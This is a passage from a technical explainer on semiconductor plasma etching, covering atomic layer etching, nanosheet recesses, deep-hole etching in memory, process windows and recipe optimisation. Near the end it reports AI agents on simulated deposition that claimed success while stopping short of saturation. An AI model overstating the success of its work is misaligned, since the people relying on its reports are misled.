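| Niobium nitride, oxygen plasma and fluorine-containing plasma | 0.177 nm | at least 36 s | 57 | at least 34 minutes |

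Continuous etching is far quicker. In *A Comprehensive Study of NF3-Based Selective Etching Processes*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) aimed to etch silicon nitride at 0.2 to 1 nm a second, a range they chose to suit both precision and mass production. At those rates, 10 nm takes 10 to 50 seconds.

These ALE times come from research recipes that nobody had tuned for speed, so they overstate the time a production tool would need. In the first process, the gas flows for 5 of the 125 seconds, the two purges together take 60, and the argon plasma takes another 60. A smaller space above the wafer would let the tool change gases faster. In an inductively coupled reactor, however, a smaller space also puts the coil closer to the wafer, where it may damage the devices electrically.

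Reducing the number of cycles is harder because the method is meant to remove very little material at a time. One option is to briefly use ions energetic enough to sputter the unmodified material. This widens the range of uses for ALE, but makes it somewhat less selective and more damaging. If a fab simply shortens the steps, the reactions may not saturate, and the etch becomes uneven again.

Most fabs would have no reason to etch a whole trench with ALE, which Catherall and colleagues consider too slow for the primary etch. Some published cycles for silicon dioxide take more than 10 minutes. Oehrlein and colleagues describe a compromise in which a conventional plasma removes most of the film and ALE is used for the "soft landing" or the overetch. Suppose the conventional etch removes 98 nm of a 100 nm film at 1 nm per second, and ALE removes the last 2 nm at 0.14 nm per cycle. Even if a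 production tool could complete a cycle in 10 seconds, the 15 cycles would take 150 seconds, longer than the 98 seconds for the conventional etch.

### Self-aligned contacts

One of the first production uses of directional ALE was making the contacts that connect a transistor to the wiring above it. The fab etches a hole through silicon dioxide down to each of the transistor's two terminals and fills it with metal. The gate stands between the terminals, with a thin wall of silicon nitride, called a spacer, on each side. If the metal touches the gate, the transistor short-circuits.

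The holes are so close to the gate that a small printing error can put one partly over the spacer. A self-aligned contact tolerates this error by using an etch that removes oxide and spares nitride. The hole then follows the side of the spacer down to the terminal, even if the mask opening is slightly misplaced. *High Performance Self Align Contact Etching with Newly developed Quasi-ALE* (Tsuji, Tabata and colleagues, 2015) explains that this method has spread as the spacing between electrodes has shrunk, and that it depends on high selectivity between the oxide and the nitride.

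The etch alternates between two main steps. In the first, a fluorocarbon plasma deposits a thin polymer over the exposed surfaces. The polymer grows thicker on nitride than on oxide because nitride has no oxygen to carry the carbon away, as in the simulations by An and colleagues.

The tool then bombards the surface with argon ions. On the oxide, the ions get through the thin polymer and make the polymer's fluorine and carbon react with some of the oxide to form gases, which leave the surface. On the nitride, the ions lose their energy in the thicker polymer, so the spacer survives. The tool then deposits more polymer and repeats the cycle.

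Both steps need limits. If the polymer grows too thick, it can block the narrow hole before the etch reaches the bottom. If the ions continue after the polymer has run out, they can sputter the spacer. The polymer on the nitride also takes several cycles to reach its steady thickness, so the spacer has less protection at the start.

Oehrlein and colleagues report that selectivity improves with more cycles of deposition and bombardment, but throughput falls. Removing 30 nm of oxide at 0.5 nm per cycle would take 60 cycles, so cutting one second from each cycle would save a minute per wafer. Toolmakers have responded with faster gas switching, faster plasma ignition and better control of ion energy. According to the roadmap, ALE has been essential for limiting spacer loss in logic chips below the 7 nm node.

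### Cutting the nanosheet stack

Nanosheet transistors need several selective etches in succession, and the two materials involved, silicon and silicon-germanium, are chemically similar. Chipmakers keep their recipes secret, and much of the recent public data comes from test structures at Fudan University in Shanghai. These structures show what a process can do on a few samples, but not how often it fails across a full production run.

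The fab cuts the stack into fins and builds the dummy gate. It then cuts down through the layers again beside the gate to make room for the terminals and expose the ends of the layers.

These vertical cuts should remove silicon and silicon-germanium at nearly the same rate, because the wall would come out ridged if one etched much faster. The selectivity that matters here is against the hard mask. *Highly Selective Isotropic Etching of Si to SiGe Using CF4/O2/N2 Plasma* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes such a cut, made through a hard mask of silicon nitride and silicon dioxide. The researchers used carbon tetrafluoride to break through the surface, then a plasma of chlorine, hydrogen bromide and helium with a strong bias to drive the ions downwards.

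Straight walls depend on small adjustments. In *Four-Period Vertically Stacked SiGe/Si Channel FinFET Fabrication and Its Electrical Characteristics*, the walls became more vertical when the bias rose from 70 to 90 volts and the oxygen flow from 2.2 to 2.5 cubic centimetres a minute. The added oxygen made up less than 0.2% of the total gas flow, but it helped a protective film form on the walls.

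### The sideways recess

The fab next etches back the ends of the silicon-germanium layers to make room for the inner spacer, the insulator that separates the gate from the terminals. Each silicon-germanium layer lies between two layers of silicon that have to stay, so ions from above can't reach it. The etchant has to enter from the exposed ends and etch sideways.

The depth of the recess must be accurate to within a fraction of a nanometre. If it is too shallow, the gate and terminals sit too close together, and the resulting capacitance slows the transistor. If it is too deep, electrical resistance rises and the gate controls the channel less well. The recess also helps set the length of the gate, so uneven recesses produce transistors that behave differently from one another.

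Sun and colleagues aimed to etch 5 nm deep. They exposed the stack to oxygen from a remote plasma for one minute, then etched for 6 seconds with radicals made from nitrogen trifluoride, and repeated the cycle five times. A remote plasma sits in a separate chamber, and only neutral particles reach the wafer. Oxygen forms a skin on both materials, but the skin on silicon appears to resist the etch better, possibly because silicon bonds more strongly to oxygen than germanium does. The oxygen step made the etch slower and more selective. Each cycle removed 0.98 nm, and the depths matched across the layers to within 0.3 nm.

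The selectivity was only 11:1, compared with 26:1 for the same recipe on plain, unpatterned films. The silicon lost a little under 0.5 nm on each side almost regardless of how long the etch lasted. The team attributes this loss to the boundary between the layers, where silicon and silicon-germanium had mixed during growth. After eight cycles the recess was 8.8 nm deep, but the silicon loss had barely changed, so the calculated selectivity rose to nearly 20:1. A selectivity figure for a nanosheet stack therefore depends on the depth of the etch as well as the recipe, so figures from different experiments may not be comparable.

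Sun and colleagues had a more selective recipe but chose this one because it was slower and gave them better control of depth. Higher selectivity would have prevented little of the loss at the mixed boundary.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Comparison and Process Optimization of Multiple Dry Etching Techniques*, compared three ways of making the recess, all without liquids:

| Method | What reaches the wafer | Variation in depth between layers | Selectivity | Silicon lost per side |
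|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma in the same chamber, bias off | Ions and radicals | about 9 nm | 3–15 | 0.78 nm |
| Remote plasma | Radicals | about 4 nm | 13–21 | 0.57 nm |
| Gas without plasma | Intact molecules | almost none | about 27 | 0.43 nm |

The ions still had an effect with the bias off, because a plasma accelerates ions through the sheath even without it. Radicals are gentler but react with most materials. Chlorine trifluoride, the gas in the third method, reacts more selectively because its molecules need less energy to transfer fluorine to germanium than to silicon.

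The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the plasma, because the other two methods used carbon tetrafluoride and oxygen. The first method also ran at a higher temperature and lower pressure. When the team tried chlorine trifluoride in the remote plasma, the etch became uncontrollable. This suggests the good result came from using the right gas and leaving it intact.

Wang and colleagues raised the selectivity to about 56:1 and reduced the variation between layers to 0.65 nm by adjusting the cleaning, temperature and pressure. The gas barely attacks oxide, so the thin oxide that forms naturally on the layers blocked the etch completely until the team cleaned it off with dilute hydrofluoric acid.

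The gas etch is also fast, so small timing errors matter more. At 25 °C it removed about 0.5 nm of silicon-germanium per second. At that rate, a 5 nm recess would take around 10 seconds, and a timing error of 0.6 seconds would change the depth by 0.3 nm. The five cycles used by Sun and colleagues take at least five and a half minutes, but they are easier to stop at the right depth.

Sun and colleagues filled their recesses with silicon nitride and etched back the excess with a selectivity of 5.4:1 over silicon. Adding more oxygen improved selectivity only slightly further and made the nitride much rougher.

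### Releasing the sheets

The later etch that frees the sheets must also go sideways, because the sheets shield the silicon-germanium between them from above. It works inwards from both edges until the two fronts meet. Liquids can do this selectively, but their capillary forces may pull the thin sheets together.

The release needs higher selectivity than the recess because it etches much further and because sheets on the same chip can have different widths. Designers use wide sheets for speed and narrow ones to save power. The etch has to continue until the widest sheet is free, so the narrowest gets a long overetch even if every film and etch rate is uniform.

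In *Influence of Device Structure and Manufacturing Thermal Budget on Channel Release Module*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this with silicon sheets about 10 nm thick, again using chlorine trifluoride without plasma. After 50 seconds the etch had freed the sheets 25 nm wide but left some silicon-germanium beneath those 50 and 80 nm wide. After 100 seconds it had freed all three. They calculated a selectivity of 87:1, and cite 49:1 for remote plasma and 1.3:1 for an ordinary inductively coupled plasma.

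Even at a selectivity of 87:1, the narrow sheets lost 0.97 nm from each side at their centre, while the widest lost 0.48 nm. Counting both sides, that is about a fifth of the thickness of a narrow sheet and a tenth of a wide one. A chipmaker could allow for this by starting with thicker silicon, but the narrow sheets would still end up thinner than the wide ones, because every sheet in a layer starts at the same thickness.

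The gaps between sheets can also vary. The metal that sets a transistor's threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which it turns on, has to fit into these gaps. TSMC's N2 process offers six threshold voltages for each of the two types of transistor, within a range of 200 millivolts. Wang and colleagues cleared gaps of 10 to 25 nm between sheets 50 nm wide within 50 seconds. They compared etch speeds at the edges of larger test pads, where the etch advanced 43 nm through the thinnest layer and 60 nm through the thickest. The thickest layer probably etched faster because gas moves in and out of a wider gap more easily.

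Earlier heating makes the release harder. When the team heated a stack to 700 °C for half an hour, germanium spread into the silicon and blurred the boundary. The etch slowed and left up to 6.8 nm of silicon-germanium in places after 50 seconds. Extending the etch to 100 seconds removed this residue, but the silicon lost 0.4 nm more per side than in unheated samples. A fab therefore has to limit the heat of every step between growing the stack and releasing the sheets, or accept more silicon loss during the release.

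Some future transistors may need the opposite selectivity, with silicon removed and silicon-germanium left in place. Positive charge moves two to three times as fast through compressed silicon-germanium as through ordinary silicon, so chipmakers would like to use it for the sheets in one of the two types of transistor. Li and colleagues found that a remote plasma of carbon tetrafluoride and oxygen etched both materials at about the same rate. Adding nitrogen raised the selectivity for silicon to 58:1, probably because nitric oxide radicals broke up the protective skin on the silicon. But the etch left pointed remnants of silicon up to 33 nm long between the sheets. Adding more carbon tetrafluoride almost eliminated them but lowered the selectivity to 39:1.

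## Aspect ratio: why deep, narrow holes etch slowly

The recesses in a nanosheet stack are only a few nanometres deep, but the memory next to the logic needs holes thousands of nanometres deep. These holes etch more slowly as they deepen. The slowdown depends mainly on a hole's aspect ratio, its depth divided by its width, so engineers call the effect aspect-ratio-dependent etching. A hole 100 nm wide and 4,000 nm deep has an aspect ratio of 40, often written 40:1.

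Wide holes therefore reach the bottom of a film before narrow holes on the same wafer. The wide holes then get a long overetch while the narrow ones finish, so the etch needs higher selectivity.

A crowded pattern can also slow an etch because it exposes more material, so the reaction uses up radicals faster and leaves fewer for each spot. *Etching Mechanism of Niobium in Coaxial Ar/Cl2 RF Plasma* (2014) calls this the loading effect. Because it depends on the exposed area, it can happen even on a flat film. An engineer can separate it from the effect of aspect ratio by comparing a wide hole with a narrow one beside it, then comparing identical holes in crowded and sparse parts of the wafer.

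### Radicals lost on the way down

Deep etches often run at a pressure of around 25 millitorr. By Flamm's rule of thumb, a molecule at that pressure travels about 2 mm between collisions, which is 20,000 times the width of a 100 nm hole. Inside the hole, it hits the walls but almost never hits another molecule. It leaves a wall in a random direction, as likely to go up as down, so most radicals that enter a deep hole come back out.

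Coburn and Winters turned this into a formula in *Conductance considerations in the reactive ion etching of high aspect ratio features* (1989). Let K be the chance that a molecule entering the hole gets through to the bottom, and S the chance that it reacts when it hits the bottom. The floor receives molecules in two ways. Some come down from the opening, and others bounce off the floor, fail to escape and hit it again:

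flux at bottom = K × flux at top + (1 − K)(1 − S) × flux at bottom

If the etch rate R is proportional to the flux of radicals, rearranging gives:

R(bottom) / R(top) = K / (K + S − KS)

For a round hole of depth L and diameter d, K is approximately 1/(1 + 3L/(4d)). The table shows the result for radicals that react half the time and for much less reactive ones.

| Aspect ratio (L/d) | K | Relative etch rate, S = 0.5 | Relative etch rate, S = 0.05 |
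|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 0.022 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

If every radical reacts at the bottom, S is 1 and the relative rate is K. At an aspect ratio of 100:1, that is 1.3%. Lill and Wang's *HAR Dielectric Cryo Etch*, a slide presentation from Lam Research, gives the same figure for the share of molecules that reach the bottom. Less reactive radicals give a higher relative rate because they can bounce off the bottom and return to it several times before they escape.

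The total etch time grows faster than the depth. With S at 0.5, a hole with an aspect ratio of 60 would take 3.7 times as long as a hole of the same width and half the depth, and about 12 times as long as it would if the etch kept its initial speed.

The formula assumes that the walls don't consume radicals and that S stays constant. *Role of neutral transport in aspect ratio dependent plasma etching* (Huard, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) explains why neither assumption is quite true. Radicals can react with the walls or pair up there into harmless molecules. On the floor, a site that has already reacted can't take another radical until an ion clears it, so S falls when radicals are plentiful.

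Because of this second point, the plasma can delay the slowdown by supplying more radicals than the floor can use. The ions then limit the etch rate, so losing some radicals on the way down makes little difference. Huard and colleagues simulated chlorine etching of the trenches between silicon fins, and in this way delayed the slowdown until the aspect ratio passed about 8. The extra radicals also made the trenches more tapered, which tends to worsen the slowdown at greater depth.

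### Ions that hit the walls

In the deepest holes, the Coburn-Winters formula still predicts reasonably well how few radicals arrive, but it predicts the etch rate poorly. In *Plasma etching of high aspect ratio features in SiO2 using Ar/C4F8/O2 mixtures*, Huang, Huard and colleagues (2019) simulated a hole 4,800 nm deep in silicon dioxide, under a resist mask with a 120 nm opening. As the hole reached an aspect ratio of 40:1, the flux of fluorocarbon radicals at the floor fell by about 97%, while the etch rate fell by 80%.

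The etching depended mainly on ions. When the team increased the supply of ions eightfold without changing the supply of radicals, the etch finished in a tenth of the time. At aspect ratios above 10:1, more than 95% of the radicals at the bottom of the hole had entered it as fluorocarbon ions, lost their charge at a wall and slowed down after several collisions. *Beam experiments for reactive ion etching of silicon (Si)-based materials* (2026) also describes reactive ions as dominant in very deep holes, where only about 1% of radicals reach the bottom.

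Ions are also lost on the way down, although they start out nearly vertical. In the simulation, they entered within 4° of vertical, with an average energy of 1,950 eV. The resist was 1,600 nm thick, so the hole was already 13 times as deep as it was wide before the etch reached the oxide. By the end, only ions within about 1° of vertical could reach the bottom without hitting a wall, and the number that did had fallen by 85%.

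An ion that grazes a wall picks up an electron and continues as a fast neutral atom or molecule, keeping much of its energy. Past an aspect ratio of about 3, these fast neutrals delivered more power to the bottom of the hole than the ions did. But a particle loses energy with each bounce and leaves at a wider angle, and after a few bounces it is moving slowly. Huang and colleagues attribute the slowdown in etching mainly to this loss of power.

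Fabs respond by accelerating the ions harder. Oehrlein and colleagues report that voltages for deep insulator etches now exceed 10,000 volts. But higher voltage gives diminishing returns. In the simulation, quadrupling the power that accelerates the ions made the etch only 2.7 times as fast. The sheath also thickened, which gave ions more chances to collide with gas on the way to the wafer, so their paths straightened less than expected.

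### Charge and waste products

Silicon dioxide is an insulator, so charge stays where it lands. Electrons arrive from all directions and mostly hit the mask and the upper part of the hole, while ions carry positive charge deeper. The positive charge repels the ions that follow.

At the start of the simulated etch, the voltage was highest at the floor of the hole. As the hole deepened, more ions hit the walls first, and the peak stayed in the upper part of the hole, where it reached 1,100 volts. This did less harm than a peak at the floor would have, because ions slowed as they approached the peak and sped up again after passing it. Even so, they reached the bottom with an average energy of 1,050 eV instead of 1,940 eV. The charge lengthened the etch from 36 to 48 minutes, and at the lowest power tested it stopped the etch before the hole reached 40:1.

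Those times are close to the 40–50 minutes that Huang and colleagues give for holes with aspect ratios of 40:1 to 50:1 in mass production. The agreement makes the simulation more credible but doesn't confirm each cause separately. Such models have many adjustable reaction probabilities, and Oehrlein and colleagues warn that they may not hold outside the conditions used to calibrate them.

Pulsing the plasma can reduce the charge in the hole. When the power switches off, electrons attach to molecules and form negative ions, which the tool can accelerate into the hole to neutralise the charge. Gottscho writes in *Plasma Etching* that pulsing reduces the part of the slowdown caused by charging.

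Waste gases have to leave by the same route. Coburn and Winters calculated that the gases could flow out without building up enough pressure for their molecules to start colliding with one another. In the simulation, carbon oxides escaped, but fragments of silicon and fluorine could settle again on the walls or floor. This narrowed the hole and slowed the etch, though less than the loss of ion power did. Products that escape can return from the plasma as ions. In the 2026 beam experiments, different silicon chloride ions affected etching differently.

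### Bowing, twisting and clogging

A deep hole can reach the bottom and still have the wrong shape:

- **Clogging** starts at the mask. Heavy fluorocarbon fragments stick around the opening and narrow it to a neck, which keeps particles out and reflects ions into the wall below.
- **Bowing** is a bulge in the upper part of the hole. Ions wear the edge of the mask into a slope, bounce off it and eventually strike the wall at a steep enough angle to etch it.
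- **Twisting** means that the hole veers away from vertical. Uneven charge on the walls can push ions to one side, and so can an uneven neck.

The cross-section can also stop being round. Few particles enter a small opening, so chance affects where they land, especially at the bottom, where fewer arrive. In the simulation, the hole stayed basically circular down to 20:1 without charge but became distorted from about 10:1 with it. Near the edge of the wafer, groups of holes can tilt because the ring around the wafer wears down and bends the sheath.

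Correcting one fault often makes another worse. The eightfold increase in ions that sped up the etch also widened the bulge from 162 to 210 nm, in a hole meant to be 120 nm wide. More polymer would protect the walls, but it would also clog the neck.

As the hole gets deeper, the mask keeps etching at nearly the same rate while the oxide etches more slowly, so selectivity falls. In the simulation, the oxide initially etched about 20 times as fast as the resist, but only about 4 times as fast by an aspect ratio of 40:1. A thicker mask would last longer, but it would also make the hole deeper from the start. This is one reason fabs use hard masks for deep holes.

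### Capacitors in DRAM

The DRAM in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs deep, narrow holes because each memory cell stores its bit as charge on a capacitor, and the amount of charge depends on the area of the capacitor's plates. To fit that area into a tiny patch of silicon, memory makers build the capacitor upwards by etching a deep hole in an insulator and lining it with thin films.

Shrinking the cell raises the aspect ratio quickly. The wall area of a round hole is π × diameter × depth, so a hole half as wide must be twice as deep to keep the same area, which makes its aspect ratio four times as high. Better insulating films can store more charge in the same area, so the hole needs less of that extra depth.

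The 288 GB of memory in one Rubin accelerator holds about 2.3 trillion bits, so it needs about 2.3 trillion working capacitors, not counting those for spares and error correction. Etching this many holes takes no longer than etching a few, but it makes rare faults important. A hole that stops short may leave a capacitor unconnected, and a bulge that breaks through to the next hole can short-circuit two cells.

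### Vias through the silicon

HBM also needs through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between its stacked dies. They are much wider than capacitor holes. A via 5 µm across and 50 µm deep has an aspect ratio of only 10, but the fab has to remove a lot of silicon to make it.

The usual method is the Bosch process, which alternates etching and coating:

1. A plasma of sulphur hexafluoride supplies fluorine atoms, which etch the silicon for a few seconds, sideways as well as down.
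2. A fluorocarbon plasma covers the walls and floor with a thin polymer.
3. Ions clear the floor but not the walls, and the fluorine etches the next section.

Each cycle leaves a small scallop in the wall. If a cycle removes 0.5 µm, a 50 µm via takes 100 cycles. Shorter cycles make smoother walls, but the tool spends more of its time switching gases.

Fluorine's low reactivity with silicon helps it reach the bottom of a deep via. Huang and colleagues put a fluorine atom's chance of reacting at 1–5% each time it hits silicon. At 5%, the Coburn-Winters formula predicts that a 10:1 via etches at 73% of its initial rate, compared with 21% if the chance were 50%. The formula suits this etch better than a capacitor etch because fluorine atoms remove most of the silicon here, but the formula leaves out the coating steps.

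The fluorocarbon also builds up inside the chamber, so the process can drift over time. *Ultrahigh aspect ratio etching and Cr mask* describes an alternative that works at room temperature and protects the hole's walls with oxygen instead. Another option is to cool the wafer far below 0 °C, where a protective layer of silicon, oxygen and fluorine forms on the walls. Oehrlein and colleagues say companies have usually preferred the Bosch process because it avoids liquid nitrogen, but modern chillers can reach quite low temperatures without it.

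### 3D flash and cryogenic etching

3D flash memory, which stores data in solid-state drives, has the most extreme aspect ratios. Flash makers stack hundreds of alternating layers of silicon dioxide and silicon nitride and etch holes through all of them at once. The holes are about 100 nm wide and 10,000 nm deep, an aspect ratio of 100. Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic Etch* notes that these chips also need deep slits and contact holes. An AI accelerator contains no 3D flash, so these etches don't directly limit how many accelerators the industry can make.

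But they have driven the development of cryogenic etching, which addresses the shortage of reactive material at the bottom of the hole. In a conventional etch, the useful neutral particles are mostly radicals, which stick to the walls near the top of the hole. On a cold surface, intact molecules can also cling weakly, without forming a chemical bond. Oehrlein and colleagues say a typical plasma contains about ten times as many of these molecules as radicals. When ions hit the layer of molecules on the floor of the hole, they make it react with the material underneath.

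The molecules may also creep down the walls to the floor. Lill and Wang propose that this explains why cold etches slow down less, but it remains a hypothesis. Cooling makes molecules stay on a surface longer but move along it more slowly, so a lower temperature isn't always better.

The choice of gas matters as much as the cold. Hydrogen fluoride (HF) reacts with silicon dioxide to form water and silicon tetrafluoride gas, and the water helps more HF react. Tomura, Honda and Kihara, of the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron, report that light gas molecules travel down the hole more easily and that the cold helps them stick to the surface. HF also leaves less polymer around the mask opening than fluorocarbons do, so the hole is less likely to clog. A film of HF and water on the walls may also conduct away some of the charge.

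Lill and Wang say the HF process etches holes with aspect ratios approaching 100:1 about twice as fast as a conventional fluorocarbon process. Lam sells these tools, and the slides don't give the conditions of the comparison.

In a more detailed experiment, *Low-temperature etching of silicon oxide and silicon nitride with hydrogen fluoride* (Lill, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two cold processes by etching the layered stack for five minutes with each. The older process, which forms HF inside the plasma from other gases, etched 1,500 nm deep. Feeding in HF directly, with about 5% phosphorus trifluoride and small amounts of other gases, etched 3,200 nm deep. The wafer was warmer than the term "cryogenic" suggests, because the plasma heated it to around 10 °C even though the chiller was set to −20 °C. An earlier process, described by Oehrlein and colleagues, ran at −70 °C and cut holes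 10,000 nm deep through more than 400 layers.

The oxide and nitride in the stack respond differently to cooling and to added gases. Cooling the wafer from 28 °C to −15.5 °C made the oxide etch 36% faster but the nitride 15% slower, because a salt forms on nitride and can impede etching. Short bursts of water plasma made nitride etch 2.4 times as fast and oxide only about 1.3 times as fast. Phosphorus trifluoride quadrupled the oxide rate but raised the nitride rate by only a fifth. Fabs also have to keep the temperature even across the wafer, since small differences can change the shape of the holes, but the surface temperature is hard to measure while the plasma is on.

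Memory makers could use cold etching for DRAM capacitors too, but the gain may be smaller because the capacitor holes run mostly through silicon dioxide. In another test by Lill and colleagues, switching to the newer cold process made the layered stack etch 2.6 times as fast, but plain silicon dioxide only 1.6 times as fast.

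## Process windows: finding settings that work on every wafer

A process window is the range of tool settings that give an acceptable result for a step. Suppose a trench must be 20 nm wide, give or take 1 nm, and each extra unit of oxygen flow widens it by 0.5 nm. The flow can then be up to 2 units above or below the setting that gives 20 nm. Most etches must also meet limits on depth, wall angle and remaining mask, and the window includes only the settings that meet all of these limits.

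A fab needs consistent results across each wafer, from one wafer to the next in the same chamber, and between all the chambers that run the step. Each kind of variation uses up part of the window. If trench widths vary by 0.4 nm either way across a wafer, by 0.3 nm as a chamber ages and by 0.3 nm between chambers, in the worst case they add up to the full 1 nm allowed. Independent variations rarely peak together, and the usual formula for combining them (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives about 0.6 nm. By the same formula, that leaves room for about 0.8 nm of variation from earlier steps.

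### Across one wafer

Uniformity is hardest to achieve near the wafer's edge, where it meets the parts of the tool around it. Oehrlein and colleagues explain that both the voltage and the chemistry change abruptly there. Each kind of particle responds differently to these changes, so a correction that straightens the ions' paths may leave the supply of radicals uneven.

The ring around the wafer softens the change, but only until it wears down, so fabs that need precise control to within 2 mm of the edge replace it often. Rings with their own power and temperature control last longer but cost more. Some newer tools use a robot to replace the ring without opening the vacuum chamber.

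The edge is a large part of the wafer's area. The outer 10 mm of a 300 mm wafer makes up 13% of the area, and the outer 2 mm makes up less than 3%.

### Drift within a chamber

The chamber changes as it processes wafers. Its walls collect material from the plasma and later release some of it, which alters the mix of gases above the next wafer. In atomic layer etching, gas from the walls can continue the reaction after the tool has pumped the chamber out, so the step is no longer self-limiting. The plasma also corrodes the walls and the chuck that holds the wafer, and loose particles from these parts can land on a chip.

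Few sensors can survive inside the chamber, so most sit outside it and record the plasma's light or the electrical behaviour of the power supply. These signals are only indirectly related to the shape of a trench. Physical measurements are slow and expensive, so fabs usually measure only a sample of wafers, according to *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026). If a fab measures one wafer in 25, a fault that begins just after a measurement can affect 24 wafers before the next one is measured.

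### Matching chambers

Two chambers with identical settings can etch differently because their parts differ slightly and have worn by different amounts. *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) describes two ways to compare them. Engineers can compare measurements of the finished wafers, which are reliable but scarce. They can also compare sensor readings taken throughout etching, which exist for every wafer. However, chambers with similar readings may still produce different trenches.

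### Variation from other steps

Errors in the deposition and printing steps before an etch also affect its result. Oehrlein and colleagues describe engineers developing wiring with a spacing of 36 nm, who had kept the thickness limits for a hard mask from the previous generation of chips. When they tested wires a metre long, the share that worked varied strongly with mask thickness, even within those limits. Choosing a new target thickness and controlling the deposition and etch more tightly greatly improved the results. Further adjustments to earlier steps brought the yield close to 100%.

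Later steps also narrow the process window. If an etch undercuts the hard mask at the top of a trench, the mask is left overhanging, and the metal liner may not cover the corner beneath it. Harder ion bombardment can trim the overhang, but it also widens the vertical connection below and may cause a short circuit. For several generations, chipmakers have avoided this trade-off by removing the hard mask before they deposit the metal, a solution that an engineer optimising only the etch might never consider.

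### Clearing residue after EUV printing

EUV printing often leaves a little resist in the gaps between resist lines, and fabs remove it with a short plasma clean called a descum. In a wiring layer, the gaps become trenches that the fab fills with metal. If the descum is too gentle, leftover resist bridges a gap and blocks the etch, which leaves a break in the wire. If the descum is too harsh, a resist line breaks. The etch then cuts through the insulator between two trenches, and the metal joins two wires that should be separate.

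Two Intel engineers who contributed to the roadmap by Oehrlein and colleagues compared increasingly aggressive gases. Nitrogen plasma, with or without hydrogen, did not reduce the bridges enough. A fluorine-containing plasma did, and the engineers then adjusted it to limit resist loss. Thicker resist would survive a harsher clean, but tall, thin lines fall over more easily.

At a line spacing of 28 to 30 nm, there is little or no margin between resist that still has strings of residue and resist that is about to break. Depositing material selectively on the resist can widen the window by patching broken lines before the main etch. No descum setting can remove bridges caused by particles in the films.

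### Too many recipes to try

Engineers call a complete set of tool settings a recipe. The main settings for an etch are:

| Setting | Main effect | What else it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Gas flows | Supply of radicals and protective film | Selectivity, wall angle |
| Pressure | How often particles collide | Direction of the ions |
| Source power | Number of ions and radicals | Wafer temperature |
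| Bias power | Ion energy | Mask wear, damage |
| Pulsing | Timing of ion bombardment and film growth | Total etch time |
| Wafer temperature | How long molecules stay on the surface | Selectivity |
| Time | Depth | Damage to the layer below |

A recipe with 11 settings and ten possible values for each has 10¹¹, or 100 billion, combinations. Testing them all in one chamber, at ten minutes per test, would take almost two million years. Testing only three values for each setting would still mean 177,147 combinations and more than three years, and such a coarse search could easily miss a narrow window. Production recipes are even more complicated, because they often have tens of steps, each with its own gases and pulsing.

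*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of one experiment at more than $1,000, including the wafer, tool time and microscopy. Engineers therefore usually test only about a hundred recipes and rely on experience to choose them.

### Why simulation doesn't replace experiments

A simulation could in principle test recipes far more cheaply, but it needs data on how likely each ion and radical is to stick to, react with or bounce off each material. Researchers have measured only some of these probabilities, which vary with energy, angle and temperature. The list of missing data grows as chipmakers introduce new materials and gases. Graves and colleagues list producing this data and storing it in shared databases among their research priorities.

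Etching is also hard to simulate because it spans such a wide range of scales. Reactions take place between atoms a fraction of a nanometre apart, while the plasma fills a chamber wide enough for a 300 mm wafer. Simulations that follow individual atoms typically cover a few thousand of them for a few trillionths of a second, and a 30-second etch lasts about ten trillion times as long. Researchers therefore use separate models for the surface, the trench and the chamber, and errors in one model carry over into the next.

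Engineers can fill the gaps by adjusting a model until it matches real etches. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) does this with microscope cross-sections of real samples, 20 of them for one of its two recipes. Engineers can use a fitted model to choose which recipes to test next, but they still have to run the tests because the model may fail outside the conditions used to fit it.

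### Engineers against algorithms in 2023

Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research turned recipe development into a game to compare engineers with algorithms. Players chose 11 settings to etch a deep hole in simulated silicon dioxide. The result had to meet six requirements, including limits on the hole's width, its bulge and the loss of mask. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, and players tried to reach the target at the lowest total cost.

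Only about 0.003% of random recipes met the target. Several moderately demanding requirements are enough to make success this rare. If six requirements were independent and 18% of recipes met each one, about 0.003% would meet all six.

Three senior and three junior process engineers played. The best, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000. At the group's average of four recipes per batch, that amount would cover 84 recipes in 21 batches. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress.

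The researchers also tested three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next experiment. The algorithms had no prior information about plasma and started with 32 random recipes. They beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 runs. The researchers let one of the unsuccessful runs continue, and it eventually reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

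The best approach was for the expert to make the early choices, narrow the range of settings, and then hand the results to an algorithm. With the best handover point and the best algorithm, the median cost was $52,000. If the expert handed over too early, the algorithm had too little information and usually cost more than the expert alone. If the handover came too late, the expert had already spent much of the money on slow fine-tuning.

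The engineers' knowledge helped them find a promising range of settings quickly. Near the target, they struggled to meet all six requirements at once, perhaps because 95% of their choices changed only one or two settings from an earlier recipe, while the algorithms changed many together.

The saving of about half is a rough figure because it compares the median of 100 computer runs with a single attempt by the best engineer. The simulator matched the trends of real etches only qualitatively, and the game left out chamber drift and differences between incoming wafers.

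Lower cost doesn't necessarily mean faster development either, because the algorithms requested one recipe at a time. At the game's prices, $40,000 buys 20 recipes in single-recipe batches, or 32 recipes in eight batches of four. If each batch took a day, the algorithm would need 20 days, while the engineer running batches of four would need eight.

### Machine learning and AI agents in 2025 and 2026

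Language models have some of the background knowledge that the algorithms in the game lacked. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on simulated atomic layer deposition, which adds a thin, self-limited layer of material in each cycle. The agents had to find gas doses just long enough to saturate the surface.

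The agents reported success in all but one of the main runs, but the doses they chose varied widely. When the reactions were slow and the first guess was far too short, the agents using o3 stopped at an average of 92% of full growth per cycle, and those using GPT-5 stopped at 86%. As in atomic layer etching, stopping short of saturation can make the result uneven. Both models are from 2025, so newer agents may well do better.

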